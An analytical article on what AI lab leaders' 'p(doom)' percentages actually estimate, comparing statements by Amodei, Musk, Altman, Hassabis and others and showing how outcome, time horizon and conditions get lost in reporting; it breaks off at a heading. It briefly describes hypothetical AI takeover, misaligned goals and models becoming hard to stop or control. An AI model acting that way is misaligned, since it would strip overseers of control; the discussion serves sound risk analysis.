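# What AI Lab Leaders' Catastrophe Percentages Actually Estimate

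## What must be specified before a catastrophe percentage means anything?

Lab leaders (the founders, chief executives and chief scientists of the companies that train the most capable AI models) sometimes put a percentage on the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. People in the field call this number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given 25%. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has given estimates as high as 20%.

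News reports tend to print the two numbers together. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) did so in reporting on a summit where the interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom). A few months earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had placed him "in the same neighborhood" as Musk. A reader will naturally conclude that the two men roughly agree and that Amodei is slightly more worried.

Amodei spoke of things going "really, really badly", while Axios described Musk's number as the risk that AI could "destroy the world". Neither phrase specifies whether anyone survives, by what date the disaster has to happen, or what the speaker assumes about safety work in the meantime. Suppose Amodei meant every very bad outcome, including a pandemic from which the world recovers, and Musk meant only the death of every human being. Musk could then be much more pessimistic than Amodei, even though his number is lower.

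### Probability without a track record

Some probabilities describe how often something happens. An insurer, for example, prices the risk of a house fire by counting fires in similar houses. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe this way, because none has happened.

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly one person believes that something will happen. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* notes that someone who gives 20% does not mean that doom has occurred in 20% of comparable cases. Philosophers use such probabilities to model states of opinion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. The teaching page *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability* sets out the usual requirement that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability.

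The probability axioms limit which estimates a person can consistently hold together. If every human dies, then billions of people die, so anyone who gives 20% to the death of all humans must give at least 20% to the death of billions. But the axioms don't determine the starting number, so two people can read the same evidence, arrive at 2% and 50%, and both be consistent.

One person can hold two different probabilities of catastrophe. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) distinguishes a person's "inside view" probability, which comes from their own picture of how things work, from the probability they finally settle on. The two can differ widely for anyone who respects colleagues who disagree.

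For most events, a bet gives a degree of belief some practical meaning. Believing something at 20% means thinking 20 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. The LessWrong post *how to define p doom and why it matters* points out that this account fails for an apocalypse. After human extinction, nobody would be left to collect on a winning ticket or pay it out. Listeners also have only the speaker's words to tell them what would count as "doom", whereas everybody already knows what would count as winning an election or a football match.

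### Outcome, time horizon and condition

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many expert forecasters were too vague for anyone to hold them to account. His remedy, as Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes it, was to tie each forecast to an objective measure and give it a deadline. Forecasts about AI need one thing more, a statement of what the forecaster takes for granted. In full, an estimate has this form:

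**P(outcome D by time T, given condition C)**

King lists several things that people mean by p(doom). One is the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, and another is the probability that it does so within 80 to 200 years. Others are conditional, such as the probability that we die shortly afterwards if somebody builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks). King also lists the same conditional probability for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. The same person could give very different percentages for each of these without changing their mind.

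**The outcome.** Widening D either raises the probability or leaves it unchanged. In a comment under King's post, one reader imagines two people who seem to be at opposite ends of the debate but expect nearly the same future. Both think humanity will very probably lose control to AI, and both doubt that AI will kill everyone. One counts loss of control as doom and reports a p(doom) of 90%, while the other counts only extinction and reports 5%.

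The definition of D must state a cause as well as an extent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* calls doom a "catch-all" for several routes to disaster. These include misuse, in which people or states deliberately use AI to do harm, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A person who worries mainly about engineered pandemics may count misuse, while the listener is thinking only of machines that escape control.

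**The time horizon.** A later T raises the probability, as a wider D does, because the outcome has more time to occur. Harford reports that AI systems forecasting for a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Without the dates, those figures would look like a disagreement between two forecasters.

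How much the time horizon matters depends on what a person believes about the pace of progress. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who doubt that current language models will lead to AGI but expect real AGI to be hard to align. Such a person can give a high probability of doom before 2100 and a low one before 2030. Some people set no time limit. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) to mean the chance that AI kills us at any point in the future.

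**The condition.** Changing C can move the number either way. People who take it as given that somebody builds superintelligence will usually arrive at a higher number than if they allowed for the chance that nobody does. People who take it as given that governments first agree on strict limits will usually arrive at a lower one. Both numbers are conditional estimates. An unconditional estimate averages over all the cases, weighting each by how likely the person thinks it is:

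**P(D) = P(D given C) × P(C) + P(D given not C) × P(not C)**

Let C be "somebody builds superintelligence before time T". The left-hand product is then the chance that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe if built, multiplied by the chance that it is built before T. The right-hand product covers the risk from weaker AI. Someone who thinks superintelligence is almost always fatal but far off can reach the same total as someone who thinks it is imminent and fairly safe, even though the two would want quite different policies.

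*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models whether two rival states would keep to an agreement on AI. The model requires the probability of catastrophe if the states do not coordinate, but the paper draws on survey answers that give an overall probability, which already allows for the possibility that they do. The required figure is therefore presumably higher than the survey figure.

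Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, wants the condition stated for a related reason. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he writes that "you want action-conditional doom", a probability that depends on what people do. The post recommends at least distinguishing the risk if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques from the risk all things considered. A commenter objected that developers will be using other techniques by the time they can build it, so a number conditional on present ones may greatly overstate the danger. The commenter also expected people to quote the conditional number as if it were a prediction about the current path. The objection is fair, and it applies to any conditional estimate that people repeat without the condition.

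### Which outcomes count

Four terms cover most of what people mean by "doom" or by AI going badly.

| Term | What happens | Do people survive? | Can humanity recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every living human dies | No | No |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humanity loses control over its future and cannot regain it | Yes | No |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, permanent disempowerment or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential | In some cases | No |
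| Broader catastrophe | Very large harm, such as a war, a pandemic or a social collapse | Yes | Yes |

Existential catastrophe includes both extinction and permanent disempowerment, which are mutually exclusive because disempowerment in this sense requires survivors. The category goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Disambiguating Doom* quotes his definition of it as an outcome that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

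A catastrophe that humanity can recover from is not existential, however terrible it is. Grey and Segerie (2025) draw the same line in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and their historical examples include the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. They reserve "existential" for losses from which humanity could never recover. A phrase as loose as "really badly" could cover both categories, and the probability that at least one of them occurs must be at least as high as the probability of either alone.

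*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues against placing these outcomes on a single scale of damage from a bad pandemic to extinction. It treats existential catastrophe as a "family of endpoints" and describes a future along three separate dimensions: whether humans are alive, whether they can sustain or rebuild a civilisation, and whether they have meaningful influence over where it goes. Its three endpoints are extinction, permanent disempowerment and irreversible civilisational collapse, in which people survive but can never adequately rebuild civilisation.

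These futures can't be ranked by the number of deaths. Humanity could permanently lose all say over its future while its population remained large, healthy and prosperous. A disaster could kill an extraordinary share of people and still leave survivors able to rebuild. One outcome can also happen without another coming first. Disempowerment, for example, might come about gradually, without any acute disaster, as people hand one decision after another to automated systems.

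An argument for one outcome therefore does not establish a more severe one. Showing that AI could wreck the world economy does not show that it could end civilisation, and an argument for human extinction must also explain how every scattered population would die. Sienicki and Sienicki state their own probabilities as the chance of a given endpoint if a specified hazardous process occurs, and hold that such a probability is uninformative without its time scope and assumptions. They add that estimates with different conditions, time horizons or definitions of the endpoint cannot be directly combined. Ranking such estimates calls for the same caution.

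Deadlines are also harder to apply to outcomes defined as permanent. An observer in 2050 could confirm that humans had not gone extinct. But if humanity had lost control by then, the observer could not be sure the loss was permanent, because humanity might regain control later.

What counts as a catastrophe also depends on values. Benthall (2026) takes the title *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from a phrase of Samuel Marks's and asks what could possibly be *similarly* bad. Under the definition of existential catastrophe, the answer is the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become, but not everyone will accept that. Someone who would be content to live under benevolent machines has no reason to count that future as doom, and may give a lower number than a colleague with the same expectations about what will happen.

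Writers also use these terms inconsistently. "X-risk" usually stands for existential risk, which is broader than extinction. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses it to mean only extinction by AI, though he says so at the start.

### How p(doom) reached the public

The term p(doom) began as shorthand among people who thought they knew one another's assumptions. The programmer Tim Tyler probably used it first, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), by which he meant the probability of the world ending from any cause.

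LessWrong's regulars and AI safety researchers came to use the term specifically for AI. Giving a number became as much a conversational habit as a forecast. Yudkowsky complained that people traded the number at parties and that it served as "some sort of weird astrological sign", and King called it a shibboleth.

The term "p(doom)" spread more widely in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning about the dangers of AI. In September 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom) on a conference stage. He gave a number, though he said he hated the term.

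In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

Many of the new readers saw the numbers in lists. The campaign group PauseAI had warned on its own list that people used different definitions and often left out the time horizon. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, likewise wrote that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

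Other writers filled in the missing parts themselves. Fortune (2026) repeated Amodei's 25% chance that the future goes "really, really badly" and explained in brackets that the future meant "our existence". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defined p(doom) only as the probability of human extinction. She also quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" but restated it a few lines later as "by 2030", which cuts off more than half of the period he named.

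## Which lab leaders have given a number, and which have declined?

At least five people who have led a major AI lab have publicly given a percentage for the chance of catastrophe: Dario Amodei and Ben Mann of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Sundar Pichai of Google have been asked but have given no number.

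| Lab leader | Date and venue | Subject of the question or answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic | October 2023, *The Logan Bartlett Show* | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation | 10–25% |
| Dario Amodei | 17 September 2025, Axios AI+ DC Summit | His p(doom) | 25% |
| Dario Amodei | 17 June 2026, Bloomberg's *The Circuit* | Collapse of civilisation | 10–25%, according to a summary |
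| Ben Mann, co-founder, Anthropic | July 2025, *Lenny's Podcast* | An existential or extremely bad outcome | 0–10% |
| Elon Musk, founder, xAI | March 2024, Abundance Summit | AI ending humanity | 10–20% |
| Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind | 2011, written interview on LessWrong | Extinction within a year of human-level AI | 5–50% |
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist, Meta | Press report, April 2024 | AI wiping out humanity | Below 0.01% |
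| Sam Altman, chief executive, OpenAI | 1 October 2025, *MD MEETS* podcast | His p(doom) | "Big enough to take seriously" |
| Sam Altman | 30 July 2026, Capitol Hill | Percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity | "Very low", no number |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive, Google DeepMind | February 2024, *Hard Fork* podcast | His p(doom) | Above zero, no number |
| Demis Hassabis | Late 2025, interview with Axios | His p(doom) | "Non-zero", no number |
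| Sundar Pichai, chief executive, Google | June 2025, *Lex Fridman Podcast* | His p(doom) | No number |

Accounts differ on how the 2025 question to Amodei was worded. Axios reported it as a question about his p(doom), but a post from the event, reproduced in TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, describes it as the probability that AI "ends in disaster".

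Amodei's latest figure is the least reliably sourced. The journalist Emily Chang interviewed him for *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), and a Chinese summary of the interview, Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), attributes to him an estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that civilisation will collapse. He gave the same range in 2023. In the interview, he may have repeated it, or Chang may have quoted it to him.

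No lab leader appears to have given a new percentage in the second half of 2026, although the subject was in the news almost daily. The new numbers came from other people. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, gave his "more than 10%" in September. In November Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI would kill or enslave his audience or otherwise badly disrupt their lives.

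Many lab heads seem never to have given a figure. Neither Wikipedia's table of p(doom) values nor PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* has an entry for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek or the head of any other Chinese lab. Both lists include two borderline cases. Emmett Shear, listed at 5–50%, ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023. Emad Mostaque gave 50% in December 2024, months after he had left Stability AI, the image-generation company he co-founded.

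### The refusals

Hassabis objects to precise percentages. In an interview, he called them "nonsense because no one knows", according to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a second-hand summary that may not preserve his exact words. He accepted that the risk was above zero and said that this alone obliged people to put significant resources into addressing it.

He was willing to forecast AGI in the same interview, saying he expected it in five to ten years and thought it would take one or two more major breakthroughs. Treating the two questions differently is defensible, because researchers can check predictions about AI's abilities against years of measured progress but have no record of AI catastrophes to check against. The difference is one of degree, though, since a forecast of AGI also depends on breakthroughs that nobody has made yet.

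His colleague Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, is a senior executive but not a lab leader as defined here. In *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, Royle (2026) quotes her answer on the odds of extinction: "It's not zero." She said anything beyond that would be guessing, and attributed her reluctance to being an engineer. She also declined to endorse Musk's optimistic prediction that money will not matter by 2036, saying that nobody can really predict what the future will look like. But she thought it would be irresponsible not to discuss existential risk.

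Altman has described the risk in several ways over the years. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he said that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", with great companies in the meantime. Afifi-Sabet (2026) revived the line in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*. Taken literally, it implies a probability above 50%, but it sounds like a joke and no list treats it as an estimate.

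In October 2025, Sam Altman called the risk "big enough to take seriously". In July 2026, a reporter stopped him on Capitol Hill and asked for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that he called the odds "very low" and would not give even a range. He said that anyone willing to name an exact figure must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future.

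That answer explains why Altman would not give an exact figure, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to give a range, since a range expresses uncertainty. He also makes predictions about more optimistic subjects. Royle reports that Altman expects college graduates to be doing well-paid jobs in space within ten years.

By September, Altman sounded more worried. He told Axios that the industry was "sailing in unknown waters", but that he did not want to go "too doomer" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*). Just over a week later, he told Fortune in an hour-long interview that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would stand up to investors if he had to pause or stop development (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). The Fortune article quotes ranges for Musk and Amodei but none for Altman.

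The two positions are hard to reconcile without a number. If the odds of extinction are very low but above zero, building the technology is still a gamble, so Altman must have in mind a level of risk below which he does not consider it one. A listener cannot tell whether that level is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

People who give numbers don't necessarily claim to know more than those who decline. Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but Scribner quotes him telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Hinton and Hassabis seem to agree about the state of the evidence but disagree about whether a guess is worth stating publicly. The argument for stating it is that words like "very low" hide disagreement, because one listener will take them to mean 5% and another 0.01%. The risk is that other people will repeat the guess as though it were a measurement,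 as some already have.

### What "non-zero" does and does not rule out

Someone can truthfully call the probability "non-zero" whether they believe it is one in a billion or 90%.

Hardly anyone who reasons with probabilities would choose the excluded value anyway. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after someone sees evidence E:

**P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)**

If P(H) is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the evidence. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a probability of zero could therefore never raise that estimate in response to warning signs. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the advice to avoid such zeros "Cromwell's rule". Following it commits a person to very little, since it also requires a nonzero probability for an asteroid strike next Tuesday.

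In conversation, "non-zero" usually means more than one in a billion, because people seldom mention risks they consider absurd. Hassabis' demand for significant resources also suggests he means a larger risk than that. But a non-zero risk does not by itself justify significant resources. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe whose cost is $1,000 trillion. The programme pays for itself only if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.01%. That threshold is low, but many non-zero probabilities are lower.

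The size of the number matters much more for the decision to build the technology at all. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner acting for humanity and finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies heavy spending on safety. If no amount of spending can bring the risk to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop the technology. A leader who says only "non-zero" gives a reason to fund safety research but leaves open whether the company should build the technology.

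The Statement on AI Risk has the same gap. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, published the one-sentence statement in May 2023. It calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Ibrahim signed it, as did Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist.

The statement names extinction, so it is clearer about the outcome than most p(doom) figures, but it gives no probability, date or condition. A signatory presumably thinks the risk is large enough to deserve governments' attention, not merely above zero, but someone at 1% and someone at 50% could both sign in good faith. Altman's and Amodei's signatures show that they agree on a priority, but not that they hold similar probabilities.

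### How answers become table entries

Wikipedia lists Altman at ">0%" and puts his words, "big enough to take seriously", in a footnote. Shendruk printed the same ">0%" in September 2026 without a footnote, under the heading "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)". By then Altman had also called the odds "very low". Together, the two phrases describe a risk that is small but too large to ignore. The ">0%" entry conveys neither part of that view, and it lists Altman among people who gave numbers even though he declined to give one.

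Wikipedia's entry for Amodei combines figures from two occasions. It gives 10–25%, dated 17 September 2025, and cites that day's Axios report, in which he said 25%. The lower bound comes from the 2023 podcast. The programmer Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, looked up the entry and described the range as Amodei's apparent probability of "something bad happening". Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", and TechRadar reports that he set it against a 75% chance of things going "really, really well", which Ronacher's description omits.

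Reports of Musk's number varied even within one week. On 9 September 2026, Scribner put it at "around 20%" and a separate Axios article put it "as high as 20%". Shontell gave 10% to 20% on 12 September, and Shendruk gave 10% to 30% on 16 September. None of them reported a new statement by Musk.

The first three versions can all come from one remark. In March 2024 Musk said the chance was about 10% or 20%. "As high as 20%" accurately gives the top of that range, but "around 20%" treats the top as a central estimate. The 30% is harder to explain, but Shendruk probably took it from an earlier version of Wikipedia's table, since her other four entries match Wikipedia's. An older copy of the table on the site Sizzltek lists 30%. Wikipedia's editors have since changed the entry to 10–20%, and the report they cite has 20% in its headline.

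The discrepancy determines whether Musk or Amodei is more pessimistic. Shontell describes Amodei's range as "slightly higher" than Musk's, which is true if Musk's range is 10–20%, but Musk's is higher if it is 10–30%.

Wikipedia dates Legg's 5–50% estimate to May 2025, but the interview it cites is from 2011. The 2025 date is the day an editor retrieved the page. A reader would take the range for a recent opinion, formed after two decades of work on AGI, but Legg gave it about a year after co-founding DeepMind and long before today's language models.

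PauseAI warns about definitions and time horizons but still ranks everyone in a single column, along with physical dangers such as Russian roulette and shark attacks. Amodei is listed just above one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette (one in six, or about 17%) and Musk a little below it, which is consistent with the midpoints of their ranges, 17.5% and 15%. However, the odds in Russian roulette can be calculated and the shark entry covers one year, while the figures around them are opinions with no stated period.

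AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, keeps a list that records the outcome beside each probability, and often a date or condition as well. The list therefore has two entries for the philosopher Toby Ord. One is a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by unaligned AI by 2120. The other is a 20% chance that humanity doesn't survive in control of its future, assuming that something more intelligent than people is created this century.

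Journalists can drop an estimate's condition even when they aren't working from a table. Christiano told his audience in November that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip" on an AI takeover. His separate, overall estimate was 20%, and only that estimate had a one-year deadline. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes both statements correctly, but his opening sentence says that a coin toss may be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". He attaches the one-year deadline to the higher probability and omits the assumption about speed.

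### The figures in an economics paper

Growiec and Prettner repeat several of these problems in an academic paper. They write that Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned estimates of about 10–25% in interviews, but only Amodei gave that range, and Altman has given no such estimate. In a footnote, they use the present tense to say that Legg "quotes" 5–50%. They list LeCun's estimate as "a confident 0%" in the text but as below 0.01% in a table. The difference matters because, under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero.

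The paper then compares the leaders' range with two other estimates. In March 2026, the average forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Ord's estimate for all causes is one in six. Growiec and Prettner describe this as the probability of extinction by 2100, but Ord was estimating the broader category of existential catastrophe, over the next hundred years.

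The Metaculus question has a deadline and counts only deaths on an enormous scale, while Amodei stated neither limit for his 25%. The comparison therefore cannot establish that the heads of AI companies consider AI several times as dangerous as the Metaculus forecasters do, although the passage suggests this and it may be true.

The paper also fits the leaders' figures into a formula:

**p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄**

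Here p₁ is the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives within a chosen period, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over decision-making. p₃ is the probability that the AI is misaligned from the start, and p₄ is the probability that, if it starts out aligned, nobody can correct its goals when they later go wrong. For Amodei, the paper sets these to 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, which gives 0.09 + 0.105, or about 20%. For Musk, it uses 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives about 15%.

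Growiec and Prettner chose these inputs to reproduce the published totals, and they warn readers not to attribute them to the two men. The formula covers only AI takeovers, and they acknowledge that it omits accidents and deliberate misuse. TechRadar understood Amodei's "badly" to include badly misused AI. If so, his probability for a takeover alone may be well below 25%, and they fitted the formula to the wrong quantity.

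None of this undermines the paper's main results, which do not depend on what any lab leader believes. Growiec and Prettner calculate how high a probability of catastrophe humanity should tolerate in exchange for faster growth, and how much it should pay to remove the risk. They decline to say what the true probability is.

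## Do the figures refer to extinction, loss of control or something broader?

Amodei is not known to have given a percentage for extinction alone. His wording suggests that he means any disaster on the scale of civilisation, whatever its cause and whether or not anyone survives. Musk has used several different phrases for much the same number, and some of them describe the end of humanity.

### Amodei's "go wrong" and "really, really badly"

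Amodei gave a percentage at a Fortune conference in Utah on 10 July 2023. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports two of his exchanges there with the journalist Jeremy Kahn. When Kahn asked about existential risks, Amodei sorted the dangers of AI by period. In the short term, he worried about bias and misinformation. In the medium term, he thought that as models improved at subjects such as biology, people could use them to do "very bad things" that they could not have done otherwise. In the long term, he thought models that act on their own might become hard to stop or control, and he placed existential risk at "the extreme end" of that concern.

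Kahn also asked Amodei whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist. He guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong".

He can't have been thinking of bias and misinformation, which he had described as problems people already faced, but he didn't otherwise say how bad an outcome had to be to count. A biological attack that killed millions of people would surely count as AI going wrong, so the natural reading includes disasters from misuse as well as existential ones. Existential risk had come up in the same conversation, which is some reason to read the number more narrowly, but he was asked a general question about optimism and answered it in general terms.

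Three months later, on *The Logan Bartlett Show*, he was more specific. He gave a 10–25% chance, reportedly of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. The range combined the risks of model failures, misuse by people or states, and conflict set off by AI. Scribner shortens this to "a catastrophic outcome".

"On the scale of civilisation" excludes a local accident but doesn't require that everybody dies, or even that the damage is permanent. The 10–25% also includes wars and attacks that people would start themselves, so it isn't the chance of AI escaping human control alone.

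When Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" in September 2025, Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that AI goes badly wrong, "specifically that it destroys humanity". Readers who see that definition beside the 25% will conclude that Amodei sees a one-in-four chance that AI will destroy humanity.

However, the definition came from Axios. Amodei disliked the term and answered his interviewer, Jim VandeHei, in his own words. He reportedly named autonomous models, national security and jobs as the dangers he meant. Few people would call mass unemployment the destruction of humanity. On the other hand, he knew what VandeHei had asked and did not say he was answering a different question.

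Other journalists paraphrased the same sentence with outcomes ranging from job losses to the end of the human race. TechRadar called the outcome a "society-ending disaster". The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* connects the number to job losses and security risks, while the article itself describes a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all".

By "really, really badly," Amodei probably meant something worse than job losses alone. He had already warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and in the conversation with VandeHei he proposed remedies, including a tax on AI companies. He was describing a problem that governments could address. The phrase sounds more like the social breakdown that might follow if they did nothing.

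Amodei's 25% and the 75% he gave to things going "really, really well" add up to 100%, leaving no probability for outcomes in between. But terrorists could use AI to engineer a pandemic that kills 50 million people, after which the world recovers and AI helps cure most cancers. Either the 25% includes disasters from which humanity recovers, or a future can go "really, really well" despite 50 million deaths. Amodei was most likely speaking in round numbers and had not assigned such cases to either side.

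By June 2026 the phrase had become "civilizational collapse", at least in the published summary of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The figure came up less than a minute after Emily Chang asked Amodei whether he saw parallels between himself and Oppenheimer. *Dario Amodei's full picture*, a newsletter article from The AI Corner, quotes him as saying in this exchange that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing and that "25% is too high". The article prints this as one continuous quotation, but the words "That's right" in the middle suggest that Chang made the plane comparison and Amodei agreed with it.

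In either case he treated 25% as a fair statement of his view. The plane crash comparison was meant to show that a 25% risk is unacceptable, which would be just as true of a collapse with survivors. It tends to make people think of extinction because a plane crash usually kills everyone on board.

Amodei could make the number much more informative by dividing it by type of risk. According to a profile published with *The making of Anthropic*, he described two main types at the UN Security Council in September 2026: misuse, for example to make biological weapons, and loss of control over increasingly capable models. He does not appear to have given a separate probability for each, and readers can't work them out from his long essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), in which he says that he does not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood".

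### Musk's "annihilation" and "goes bad"

At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, Musk put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10% or 20%. He reportedly also used the word "annihilation" in 2024 and 2025. Readers can fairly take those statements as estimates of extinction, since annihilation leaves no survivors.

Musk's wording in October 2024 was weaker. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, reports that he said in an interview at an investment summit in Riyadh that AI was most likely going to be great but that there was a chance, "10% to 20%, that it goes bad". On its own, "goes bad" is as vague as Amodei's "go wrong". Musk also called AI "a significant existential threat" at the summit, so he evidently had something very serious in mind. But he attached no number to that remark, and an existential threat need not be a threat of extinction.

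He was similarly vague in July 2025, after xAI released its Grok 4 model. Axios quotes him as saying that AI would most likely be good and that, if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". He gave no percentage then.

In 2026 Musk discussed the risk with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist. The Hong Kong technology columnist Francis Fong wrote afterwards that Musk gave autonomous systems and robots a 10 to 20 percent chance of "annihilating humanity". Fong was paraphrasing, so "annihilating" may be his word rather than Musk's. If the paraphrase is accurate, the figure refers to extinction. It also covers fewer kinds of causes than Amodei's range, because Fong describes robots that become dangerous through faults or misaligned objectives and does not mention people using AI as a weapon.

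Musk has given 10–20% both for AI ending humanity and for AI going bad. Ending humanity is only one way for AI to go bad, so the second probability must be at least as high as the first, and it should be noticeably higher for anyone who also worries about AI-enabled wars or permanent dictatorships. Musk may give the same range for both because he thinks nearly every bad outcome ends in extinction. He may have different parts of the range in mind, perhaps 10% for extinction and 20% for all bad outcomes. Or he may treat the phrases as interchangeable and repeat a number he has settled on.

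The last explanation seems the most likely, because his number has changed little while his wording has varied. It would mean that "goes bad" also referred to extinction. But this is a guess about how he talks, so it is safer to count as extinction estimates only the statements that mention the end or annihilation of humanity.

Among the other lab leaders who have given a number, Shane Legg and Yann LeCun were also referring to extinction, while Ben Mann's figure is closer in breadth to Amodei's.

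### How much a combined figure reveals about extinction

Amodei's 10–25% reportedly combines several dangers. Let M be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that the models themselves cause, U one that results from misuse, and W one that results from conflict. His range is then an estimate of the probability that at least one of them happens. That probability has a lower and an upper limit:

**largest of P(M), P(U), P(W) ≤ P(M or U or W) ≤ P(M) + P(U) + P(W)**

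Widening an outcome can never reduce its probability, so the combined figure is an upper bound on the probability of each danger it includes. If Amodei gives 25% to all the dangers together, he cannot consistently give more than 25% to catastrophes that the models cause, but he could give them 24% or 2%.

The sum of the separate probabilities is an upper limit because the dangers can overlap. If a government attacks a rival with AI and the attack starts a world war, that future involves both misuse and conflict, so adding the probabilities would count it twice. Someone could give each of the three dangers a 10% probability and have a total of 25% if the overlaps account for 5 percentage points.

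The causes show how a disaster might begin but not how many people would survive it. For that, the total has to be split by outcome:

**P(AI causes extinction) = P(AI causes extinction, given that things go really badly) × P(things go really badly)**

This equation holds because things have gone really badly in any future where AI kills everyone. The last term is Amodei's 25%. The term before it is the probability that a bad future ends in extinction. He has not given that number, and it could be anything from 0 to 1. If he thinks that 4% of the bad futures end in extinction, his probability of extinction is 1%. If he thinks that 80% of them do, it is 20%. His probability of extinction could therefore be anything up to 25%.

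To match Musk's 10–20% for the end of humanity, Amodei would have to believe that 40–80% of the bad futures end in extinction. If he put that share below 40%, he would consider extinction less likely than Musk does.

The share of p(doom) that is extinction by 2050 varies a great deal between people who have stated both numbers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12% on a podcast and put extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, a share of at least three-quarters. A commenter on LessWrong who thought that share far too high gave 60% for doom but only 10% for extinction by 2050, a share of one in six. If the chance of things going really badly is 25%, Buterin's share implies about a 19% chance of extinction by 2050, and the commenter's about 4%.

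The missing share also matters for claims that people in the industry agree. After Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, Axios wrote that the field's most influential people had echoed his position for years, citing Geoffrey Hinton, Musk and Amodei. Hinton's 10–20%, as Axios describes it, does concern extinction. Amodei's 25% supports the claim only if he attributes more than two-fifths of it to extinction. He may well do so, and he may agree with Hubinger entirely, but we can't tell from the 25% figure.

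### How Paul Christiano separated the outcomes

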